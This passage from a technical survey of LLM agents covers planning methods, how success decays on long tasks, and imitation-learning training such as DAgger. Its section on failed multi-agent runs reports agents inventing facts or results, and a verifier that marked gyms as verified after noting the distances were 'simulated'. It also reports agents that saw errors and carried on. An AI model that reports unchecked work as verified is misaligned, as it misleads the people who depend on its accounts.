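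The researchers then made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to 0, and it used about 850 more tokens per question. ReWOO's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 13.2%, but its token use fell slightly instead of rising, since it follows a fixed plan and cannot loop. GPT-3.5 got 37.8% right when asked directly, so either agent would have done much better by ignoring its tools and answering from memory. ReAct scored 0 partly because the version tested had no such fallback. Yao and colleagues had already given their agent a chain-of-thought fallback for runs that did not finish, and a similar one would probably have produced many correct answers here.

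### A 7B planner

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to do the planning. GPT-3.5 wrote 4,000 plans, which they call blueprints, for questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and they kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers. They then used LoRA and one consumer graphics card to train Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B tuned to follow instructions, on these blueprints.

ReWOO did about as well on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA with this model as the planner as it did with GPT-3.5. None of the planners had exemplars in the prompt. The training questions came from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so only StrategyQA tests whether the skill transfers. The training blueprints used just two tools, Wikipedia and a language model, but the trained planner could also use Google and a calculator when the prompt described them. Xu and colleagues base this claim on reading its plans and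 give no score.

Blueprints are simpler training data than full trajectories because they contain no tool results. The planner reads only the request, so the small model's own mistakes cannot lead it into unfamiliar situations, which is the usual weakness of imitation learning. For the same reason, it cannot correct those mistakes.

### When the next call depends on the last result

ReWOO's labels let a plan pass a name or a number from one call to the next, but the agent cannot choose a different call after seeing a result. Xu and colleagues describe plans that look up a person on Wikipedia and then use a language model to extract the person's age, which fails when the page does not give an age. In another example, a search for the singer Melanie C returned only a list of similar Wikipedia titles. An agent that reads each result could have picked a title from the list. ReWOO went on to the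 next planned call, and the language model happened to supply the answer anyway.

Household tasks show the problem most clearly. In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to put a vase in a safe, in a room with 27 places where the vase might be. A planner that hasn't seen what is in them has to schedule a visit to every one, while a ReAct agent can stop searching as soon as it finds a vase. Xu and colleagues concede that relying fully on advance planning is impractical here.

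*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) tests the idea on newer models. Its agent writes a plan, runs it with ordinary code and checks the record of the run for failed calls and thin results. If the check fails, the model may revise the plan once. A run therefore takes two or three model calls, however many tools it uses. The paper compares this agent with a ReAct agent on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planning agent scored higher in 16 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs and cost 12% less overall ($6.29 against $7.12).

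The split between benchmarks is more informative than the total. Planning won with all four models on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where one or two foreseeable lookups usually suffice. On HotpotQA, ReAct won with three of the four:

| Model | Planning first, HotpotQA (%) | ReAct, HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0 | 16.7 |

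Enabe explains that when a question needs two searches, the right second query often depends on a name found only in the first search's results. ReWOO handled such questions, probably because it used a language model between the two searches to pick out the name. Enabe's agent instead fills in the missing inputs with fixed rules.

Enabe tested each pairing on only 50 questions in one run, and notes that gaps below about 10 points may not be significant. The ReAct baseline also looks broken in places. On NQ-Open, a set of ordinary Google queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% with ReAct and 38% with planning. A model that strong must know some of the answers, so its ReAct answers were probably worded in a way that exact-match scoring counted as wrong.

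### Replanning and parallel calls

Two other groups addressed this problem in 2023 by keeping the plan but making it less rigid. In *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its plan as a Python program divided into sub-goals, each ending with a check that the sub-goal has been met. If the check passes, the program continues, and it can call the model to pick a detail out of a result. If the check fails, the model reads a report of what happened, rewrites the plan and resumes from the step that failed. In the paper's example, the agent has to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The first plan fails because the agent tries to wash the lettuce before going to the sink, and the revised plan sends it there first.

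On ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner won 80.6% of games and ReAct 47.8%, although AdaPlanner had half as many exemplars. AdaPlanner's use of Python contributed to the gap, along with replanning. When Sun and colleagues replaced the Python with plain English, AdaPlanner's score fell to 46%, about the same as ReAct's. They think code leaves the model less room to make things up.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) designed the planner in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* to reduce waiting time. It writes a graph of which calls depend on which others. The harness starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, so independent calls run at the same time, and the planner can write a new graph after seeing the results. They tested the method on HotpotQA's comparison questions, which need two independent lookups, such as whether two film directors had the same nationality. With GPT-3.5,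 the time per question fell from 7.1 seconds to 4.0 and the input from 2,900 tokens to 1,300, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. On a task that needed eight independent searches, the speed-up was 3.7 times. Independent lookups are the easiest case for advance planning, and the HotpotQA test left out questions in which one lookup depends on another.

Parallel calls can also reduce the need for prediction. In the WebShop store, the system opened all ten search results at once and then chose a product. It bought the right item 48.2% of the time, compared with 19.8% for ReAct, but took 10.5 seconds instead of 6.0. Kim, Moon and colleagues found that ReAct tended to choose a product before seeing enough of the others.

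### Plans written as programs

Parallel calls are now a standard feature of commercial models. In a newer technique, the model writes a program that makes many tool calls. Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes Python code in which each tool is a function. The code runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call until the developer's system returns a result. Only the program's final output goes into the model's context. For example, a script can look up the expenses of 20 employees and return only the names of those who overspent. The ordinary loop would need 20 model calls and would add thousands of expense lines to the transcript.

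Such a program is more flexible than a ReWOO plan because it can contain loops and conditions. It can try servers in turn until one responds, or read a summary when a file is too long. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, describes a script that filters a 10,000-row spreadsheet so that the agent sees five rows. A program can therefore handle a call that depends on an earlier result if the model can write the rule in advance. It does not help when the model has to reason about the result itself.

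In Anthropic's internal tests, the technique cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores did not change and the cost rose by about 8%. Anthropic advises developers to measure their own traffic before switching.

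Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared tool calls written in code with ordinary structured calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Code was at least as accurate for 11 models. The other three, all from OpenAI, often wrote scripts that crashed because of badly formed line breaks. Code used fewer tokens only above about 26 parallel calls, because its instructions are longer. It also avoided a limit on structured calls in Claude Sonnet 5, which made every call correctly when issuing up to 70 at once but failed every time at 100.

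On chains of dependent calls, code took roughly half as long for 13 of the 14 models. This is weak evidence that advance planning works when calls depend on each other, because the test tools merely repeat their inputs. In one task, the model was supposed to compute a circle's circumference with one tool and pass it to another, but it did the arithmetic in the script and never needed the first tool's answer. Patel and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to tools whose return values affect later calls, which is where open-loop plans fail.

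Agents may do some work better with only a command-line shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents doing office tasks, found that a shell-only agent beat both direct tool calls and code-written calls on quality and cost. Code-written calls used fewer tokens than direct calls, with similar or slightly better results. The study recommends the shell where the operator can isolate it safely, and code-written calls where security rules limit the agent to approved tools.

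### Choosing how to plan

Should an agent decide for itself when to plan ahead? Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested four ways of planning:

- A fixed plan, as in ReWOO, which the agent never revises.
- A sequential plan, which it can revise after each step.
- A hierarchical plan, in which one model call splits the task into sub-goals and hands them to others.
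- A search, in which the agent runs several candidate plans and a judge picks the best attempt.

They used Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two benchmarks of web browsing, Mind2Web and WebArena.

ReAct agents given a plan in their prompt often did not follow it. On every benchmark except WebArena, they carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. They followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, Qwen followed 36% of its plans with four or five steps and 1% of those with eight to ten. Leaving a plan can be the right response to a surprising result, so this does not necessarily mean that the agents did badly. But when the harness enforced the chosen way of planning, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

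The fixed plan was not the best method on either benchmark. Search did best on ALFWorld, as one would expect when the agent can't know in advance where an object is, and hierarchical planning did best on SWE-bench Verified. Search can make several attempts at a task, which is possible in a simulated house but not in many real jobs. The best method sometimes changed with the model. In every pairing of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a method for each task did worse than always using the single best one. Adding a few examples of tasks matched with planning methods to the prompt raised success by between 0.4 and 16 points.

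## How success falls as tasks get longer

The agents in the search and planning experiments mostly took fewer than ten steps. Current agents can take hundreds, and an error rate that hardly matters over five steps can make a run of hundreds fail. The effect depends on whether the agent notices its mistakes and can undo them.

### Independent errors, with and without repair

Suppose that a task has $N$ necessary steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. The task succeeds only if every step is right, so

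$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

With $p = 0.99$, this drops below one half at 69 steps.

| Steps | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 3% | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

If an agent gets each step right with independent probability $p$, its chance of completing a task falls to one half after roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ steps. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

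In this model a single mistake ends the run. But an agent that reads each result may notice a mistake and fix it. Let $e$ be the probability that an agent on the right track makes an error at a given step, and $r$ the probability that an agent on the wrong track repairs it at a given step. If $w_t$ is the chance of being on the wrong track after $t$ steps, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-r)\,w_t + e\,(1-w_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\Bigl(1-(1-e-r)^t\Bigr)$$

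If an agent goes off track with probability $e = 0.01$ at each step and recovers with probability $r = 0.2$, the share of runs that are off track rises to 4.3% after ten steps and then levels off at $0.01/0.21$, or about 5%. Without recovery, the same agent would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

This assumes that the agent can undo every error. It can't undo some, such as an email sent to the wrong customer or the deletion of a file with no backup. If one error in ten is permanent, the success rate is about 87% at 100 steps and 37% at 1,000. Repair still makes much longer tasks possible, but success on very long tasks depends on avoiding permanent errors.

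Both calculations also hold the error rate constant. The rate may rise during a run as the growing transcript makes the model less accurate. It may also rise because an agent trained by imitation drifts into situations its training never covered, and the expected number of errors can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

### Ten models at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in a ReAct loop and three more times in a harness that added a scratchpad. This produced 23,392 completed runs, most of which a program could score by running tests or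 comparing files.

These are the success rates in the ReAct loop for five of the models, and the average for all ten:

| Model | Up to 5 min (%) | 5–30 min (%) | 30–120 min (%) | Over 120 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
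| Mean of ten models | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They estimate the independent case by treating a 5–30 minute task as two short tasks in a row and a 30–120 minute task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, which gives an expected success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, on the 30–120 minute tasks, but its actual rate was 22.2%.

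Most of the other models don't fit this conclusion. Under the same rule, six of the ten models fall below their predictions at 5–30 minutes, one of them only slightly, but only two do at 30–120 minutes. The average is also higher than predicted, since $0.763^4$ is about 34% and the ten models averaged 50.5%. That comparison is a little unfair, because strong models lose far less than weak ones when their scores are raised to the fourth power, but averaging the ten separate predictions still gives only about 46%. If the longest tasks count as eight short ones, all ten models beat their predictions there.

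The faster decay holds for Qwen3 30B, which ran with its reasoning mode off, and for some weaker models at medium length, but it is not general in these data. The factor of four is also uncertain because it is based on how long tasks take people, not on how many steps the agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The harness also stopped any run that used 120,000 input tokens or made the same call three times within six steps, so some failures on long tasks may reflect those limits.

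Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. The scratchpad didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on long tasks, and it lowered the scores of six models.

### What correlated errors do

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decay to positively correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. In an appendix, they derive a bound in which this correlation makes success on all steps less likely, but the effect has the opposite sign. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both succeed is $1 - 0.1 - 0.1$ plus the chance that both fail. That is 81% if the errors are independent and 90% if the steps always fail together, because the second error then occurs only in runs that have already failed.

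What matters is where the errors fall. In each row below, a 100-step task has an average error rate of 1% per step and no repair:

| Where the errors fall | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently and evenly across steps | 37% |
| On two hard steps, each of which fails half the time | 25% |
| On one step that always fails | 0% |
| All in the same one run out of every hundred | 99% |

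For the same average error rate per step, more runs succeed when errors cluster in a few bad runs than when they are spread evenly. Fewer succeed when errors cluster on a few hard steps, because every run has to pass through those steps.

An agent that stays confused is better described by a low repair rate, which would explain why long runs end badly without any change in the error rate. Khanal and colleagues also point out that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign of correlated errors, but a run that fails at its first subtask has few earlier errors to be correlated with. It seems more likely that the start of a long task is harder.

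### The same steps inside a longer task

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested whether a step becomes harder just because the task is longer. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the last result by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The 24-step version of a problem is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length, without tools.

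The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. If the errors were spread evenly across steps, the error rate per step would have risen from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The result held in three further experiments with new problems. In one of them, which used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps.

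Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in success came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps with the same lists made little difference. In one experiment, the extra errors were concentrated near the point where the short version of the task ended. On steps 19 to 24, runs that had been correct until then went wrong 1.8% of the time if the task was about to end and 13.4% of the time if it continued.

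These are written sums, not tool calls, and the models are small. Still, the result undermines measuring $p$ on short tasks and raising it to a higher power to predict success on longer ones, because $p$ can fall as the task grows.

### Mistakes that nobody repaired

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where long runs go wrong, using 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents pass work to each other. For each run, an annotator found the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then looked for anything later in the record that contradicted it.

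The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, and made-up facts or results for 26%. In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

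Noticing a problem didn't help much either. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the wrong belief or plan. The agents changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in another form.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run from outside their sample, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In the repair model, this corresponds to an $r$ close to zero.

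The annotator was a language model, Claude, and the team has no measure of how well human annotators would agree with it. They did compare its annotations with human labels of the "decisive" mistake, which exist for 88 of the runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, and Claude marked an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. The instructions asked for the earliest fault, which biases the median toward early steps. Knowing that a run failed also makes contrary evidence easier to spot. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs in which an agent repaired a mistake and succeeded, so it can't show the general repair rate.

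The agents did not cause all of the failures. In one of the two source collections, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### Hard steps and early choices

Retrying a step helps only if the errors are partly random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* on two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping (swapping two blocks of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping). They put the optimal strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per model call, with no tools and no history, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the strategy.

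On Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few failed more than half the time once the puzzle reached 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves. Sampling each move several times and taking a vote raised o4-mini's success from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side. With 12, success was only 16% even with voting, because the same wrong move kept winning the vote on the hard steps.

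Pushkin and Abbé raised success with 12 pieces to 56% by having the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, then combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. They suggest that looking ahead reveals contradictions that don't show up in a single move. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so a second model might catch errors that the first one repeats.

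Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found a similar bottleneck at the start of a task. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a graph that always contained a valid route. One version picked the best-scoring move at each step, a second kept several candidate routes, and a third simulated a few moves ahead before choosing. The first two often chose moves that looked good at first but led nowhere, and they rarely recovered from an early mistake.

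All three versions did about equally well when the researchers forced the right first move, and all three failed when forced into a trap, so the first decision explained most of the difference between them. However, the model is small and old, and looking ahead is easy when the agent can simulate every move. An agent that sends emails or edits a live database can't preview the results of its actions unless someone builds a way to do so.

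### Step limits in different kinds of work

Nobody has found a single number of steps at which agents fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either inserted steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, such as permission checks, or chained separate tasks together. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, at each length.

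The two models failed at different points. On website tasks, success dropped sharply when the tasks got only slightly longer. Success lasted longer on operating-system and database tasks, and it fell steeply from the start on robot tasks. In general, success stayed fairly stable for a while and then dropped sharply. A fixed $p$ cannot produce that shape, because $p^N$ loses the most points in its first steps and flattens out later. The drop fits an error rate that rises with length, as in Zhao's sums. The levels differ in size between settings, since one added level can mean one extra action in an operating system and three in a database.

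Khanal and colleagues saw a similar spread between kinds of work. They also gave credit for each completed subtask. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A step limit measured in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

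### How long the best agents last

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates how long a human expert takes on each of its tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

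The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. By then the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

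These tasks mostly have checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The exact horizons are uncertain because few people have timed the tasks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

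An agent is dependable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the independent-error model to human time, assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Under that assumption, the agent's 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour work week would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about seven to ten hours.

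The curves fall more slowly than a constant failure rate implies, and Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same effect. Suppose an agent's $p$ stays at 0.99 throughout each task in one half of its tasks and at 0.999 throughout each task in the other half. It completes 64% of 100-step tasks. A single fixed $p$ fitted to that result would predict 10% at 500 steps, but the agent completes 31% because it still finishes most of the easier tasks.

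METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ this much. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to a figure Zhao takes from that work, every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again, much as the voting agent did on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping. Fithian also found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so part of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked.

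### What prompting and training can change

Prompting and training can each lower the error rate, raise the repair rate, or do both. The wrong-track share $w_t$ levels off at $e/(e+r)$, which depends only on the ratio of the error rate $e$ to the repair rate $r$. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 20%, either halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate cuts the wrong-track share in a long run from about 4.8% to 2.4%.

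A stronger frozen model, clearer tool descriptions or SFT on the task should each lower $e$. SFT should raise $r$ only if the recordings contain mistakes and recoveries, as some of FireAct's did. In RL the model makes its own mistakes and can practise recovering from them.

The harness can raise the repair rate without any training, for example by having a second model check the work. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of their failures, but they didn't rerun the agents to test this. A checker from another model family seems better, since the puzzle results suggest that different models fail on different steps. If a model reliably gets one step wrong, more attempts won't help, and the builder has to change the model, the instructions or the step. Permanent errors require the same changes, or a rule that the agent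 must ask before acting.

These differences have little effect on short tasks. Suppose a fine-tuned agent errs on 0.5% of steps and never repairs an error, while a prompted agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 20% of its outstanding errors at each step. Over five steps, the fine-tuned agent's success rate would be 97.5% and the prompted agent's 96.7%. Over 100 steps, the rates would be 61% and 95%.

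## Coding agents trained by imitation, correction and reward

An agent trained on recorded runs may make more errors as its own run goes on. Supervised fine-tuning trains a student on a teacher's runs, and a good teacher rarely opens the wrong file and spends ten steps editing it. The student eventually will, and must then choose its next step from a transcript unlike any in its training data. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead to is called covariate shift. Roboticists worked on the problem long before language models could use tools, and in 2026 several groups applied the roboticists' main remedy to agents that write code, search and use a terminal.

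### How one slip can spoil a run

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how errors accumulate. If a student disagrees with its teacher on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the teacher's own runs, and a bad step costs at most 1, then the student's expected cost when it acts alone for $T$ steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as $\epsilon T^2$. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 50 steps, the bound is $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$, so half of the steps can go wrong even though the student copied the teacher 99% of the time in training.

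The bound is so high because $\epsilon$ is an average over all steps, and the errors may all occur where they do the most damage. Suppose a student gets the first step wrong in half its runs and copies the teacher perfectly on all later steps. Its average error rate over 50 steps is 1%. If a wrong first step leads to a state it can't recover from, half its runs lose all 50 steps, for an average loss of 25 steps per run.

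| Student with an average error rate of 1% | Expected bad steps out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly, each costing one step | 0.5 |
| Errors spread evenly, no way back after the first | 10.9 |
| All errors on the first step, no way back | 25 |

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human drove some laps, and a student model learned from them to steer using the screen image. Extra laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and few showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the teacher had never been in that position.

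### Asking the teacher about the student's mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the teacher's advice on situations that the student reaches:

1. The teacher does the task, and the student trains on the recordings.
2. The student does the task while a program records every state it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
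4. The new pairs of state and action join the dataset, the student trains on all of it, and the process repeats from step 2.

The teacher can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a weak student does not spend the whole run stuck. In round $i$ the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student otherwise. The method's guarantee requires the average of the $\beta_i$ to shrink towards zero over the rounds. In the experiments, the simplest schedule, in which the teacher acts only in the first round, often worked best.

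With enough rounds, the student's extra cost is at most about $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover in a step or so, $u$ is about 1 and the extra cost over 50 steps is about 0.5 instead of 25. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. DAgger's guarantee is therefore stronger for an agent that edits files under version control than for one that sends emails.

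The $\epsilon$ in this formula is also a different quantity, measuring errors on the states visited during data collection. These include states the student reached through its own mistakes, which a small model may find harder to handle than those in the teacher's cleaner runs. This was not a problem in the kart game, where the student trained on one extra lap per round, almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell off after fifteen.

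### When plain imitation doesn't compound

Behaviour cloning, the older name for this kind of SFT, may be better than its reputation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth in error depends on which loss the trainer uses. The older analysis measures the share of steps on which the student differs from the teacher. Language-model trainers instead minimise the SFT loss, a log loss summed over the whole run. Minimising this loss fits the probability of entire runs, and with enough recordings it limits the chance $\rho$ that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a run.

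That chance is the same whether one measures it on the teacher's runs or the student's, because the two follow the same course until the first departure. Covariate shift therefore drops out of the calculation. If $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn, the student loses at most $R\rho$ compared with the teacher. For $n$ recorded runs, this gives

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

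where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^\star$ the teacher, $\hat\pi$ the student, $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies the student could learn, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the run does not appear. If a checker scores a task once, as pass or fail, $R$ is 1 however long the run is. If every step earns a reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length, as it does with DAgger.

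The worst-case student from before, which errs on the first step in half its runs, has $\rho = 0.5$ and still loses 25 steps out of 50. So the two results are consistent. What Foster and colleagues add is that training with the log loss on enough recordings won't leave such a student behind, provided that several conditions hold:

- The student must be able to represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. If it can't, the length of the run can come back into the bound, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
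- The student must use the same weights at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, there is more to learn as runs get longer, and correction by the teacher helps.
- The teacher must always do the same thing in the same situation. If it chooses at random among several actions, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes about four times as many recordings. When every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can then grow with $T^2$ again.

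Under the first two conditions, Foster and colleagues also construct problems on which no method can beat cloning by more than a constant factor, even if it can ask the teacher for advice during training. But they give an example in which advice helps. The teacher's first action is too complicated to learn from few recordings, while the correction on the second step is simple. A student that can ask for help skips learning the first action and learns the correction.

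They tested the theory by training student networks to imitate already trained networks of the same architecture. The students' shortfall did not grow with the length of the run in a walking simulation or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex network.

Training an agent to copy a language model breaks at least one of the conditions, because the teacher usually samples its text at random. It probably breaks another when a model with 4 billion parameters copies one with 30 billion. Whether the student's errors compound in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment.

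### Sharing the controls turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, ran such an experiment on coding agents. The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. They trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that a program can run, and worked in a harness called OpenHands. There were five rounds of 512 tasks each. At every turn of a run:

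1. The teacher reads the transcript so far and writes the step it would take.
2. With probability $\beta$, the harness runs the teacher's step. Otherwise the student writes its own step and the harness runs that.
3. The tool result joins the transcript. The program stores the teacher's step as the label for this turn, whoever acted.

The student then trains to reproduce the labels with the ordinary SFT loss, but the transcript can now contain the student's mistakes, followed by what the teacher would do next.

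The probability $\beta$ that the teacher took a given turn was 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three, so the teacher took about 72% of the turns on average. Even in the last rounds, the chance that the student would take five given turns in a row was $0.4^5$, or 1%. The students therefore rarely had the chance to make a long run of mistakes during training, and the schedule does not meet the original condition that the teacher's average share should shrink towards zero. A second version, named after an older method called AggreVaTe, comes closer to having the teacher recover from the student's real mistakes. The student takes up to 40 turns by itself and the teacher finishes the run.

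The study compares both versions with SFT, with GRPO and with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation the student does the whole run alone, and the teacher scores every token the student wrote. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence between the two models,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \log \pi_e(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

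where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_e$ the teacher, $s$ the transcript so far and $a$ the text that the student writes next. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the token gets a weight of $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$ and training makes it less likely. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many closed models don't reveal. It also starts slowly with a weak student, because many of the first runs fail early and the teacher spends its effort scoring hopeless transcripts.

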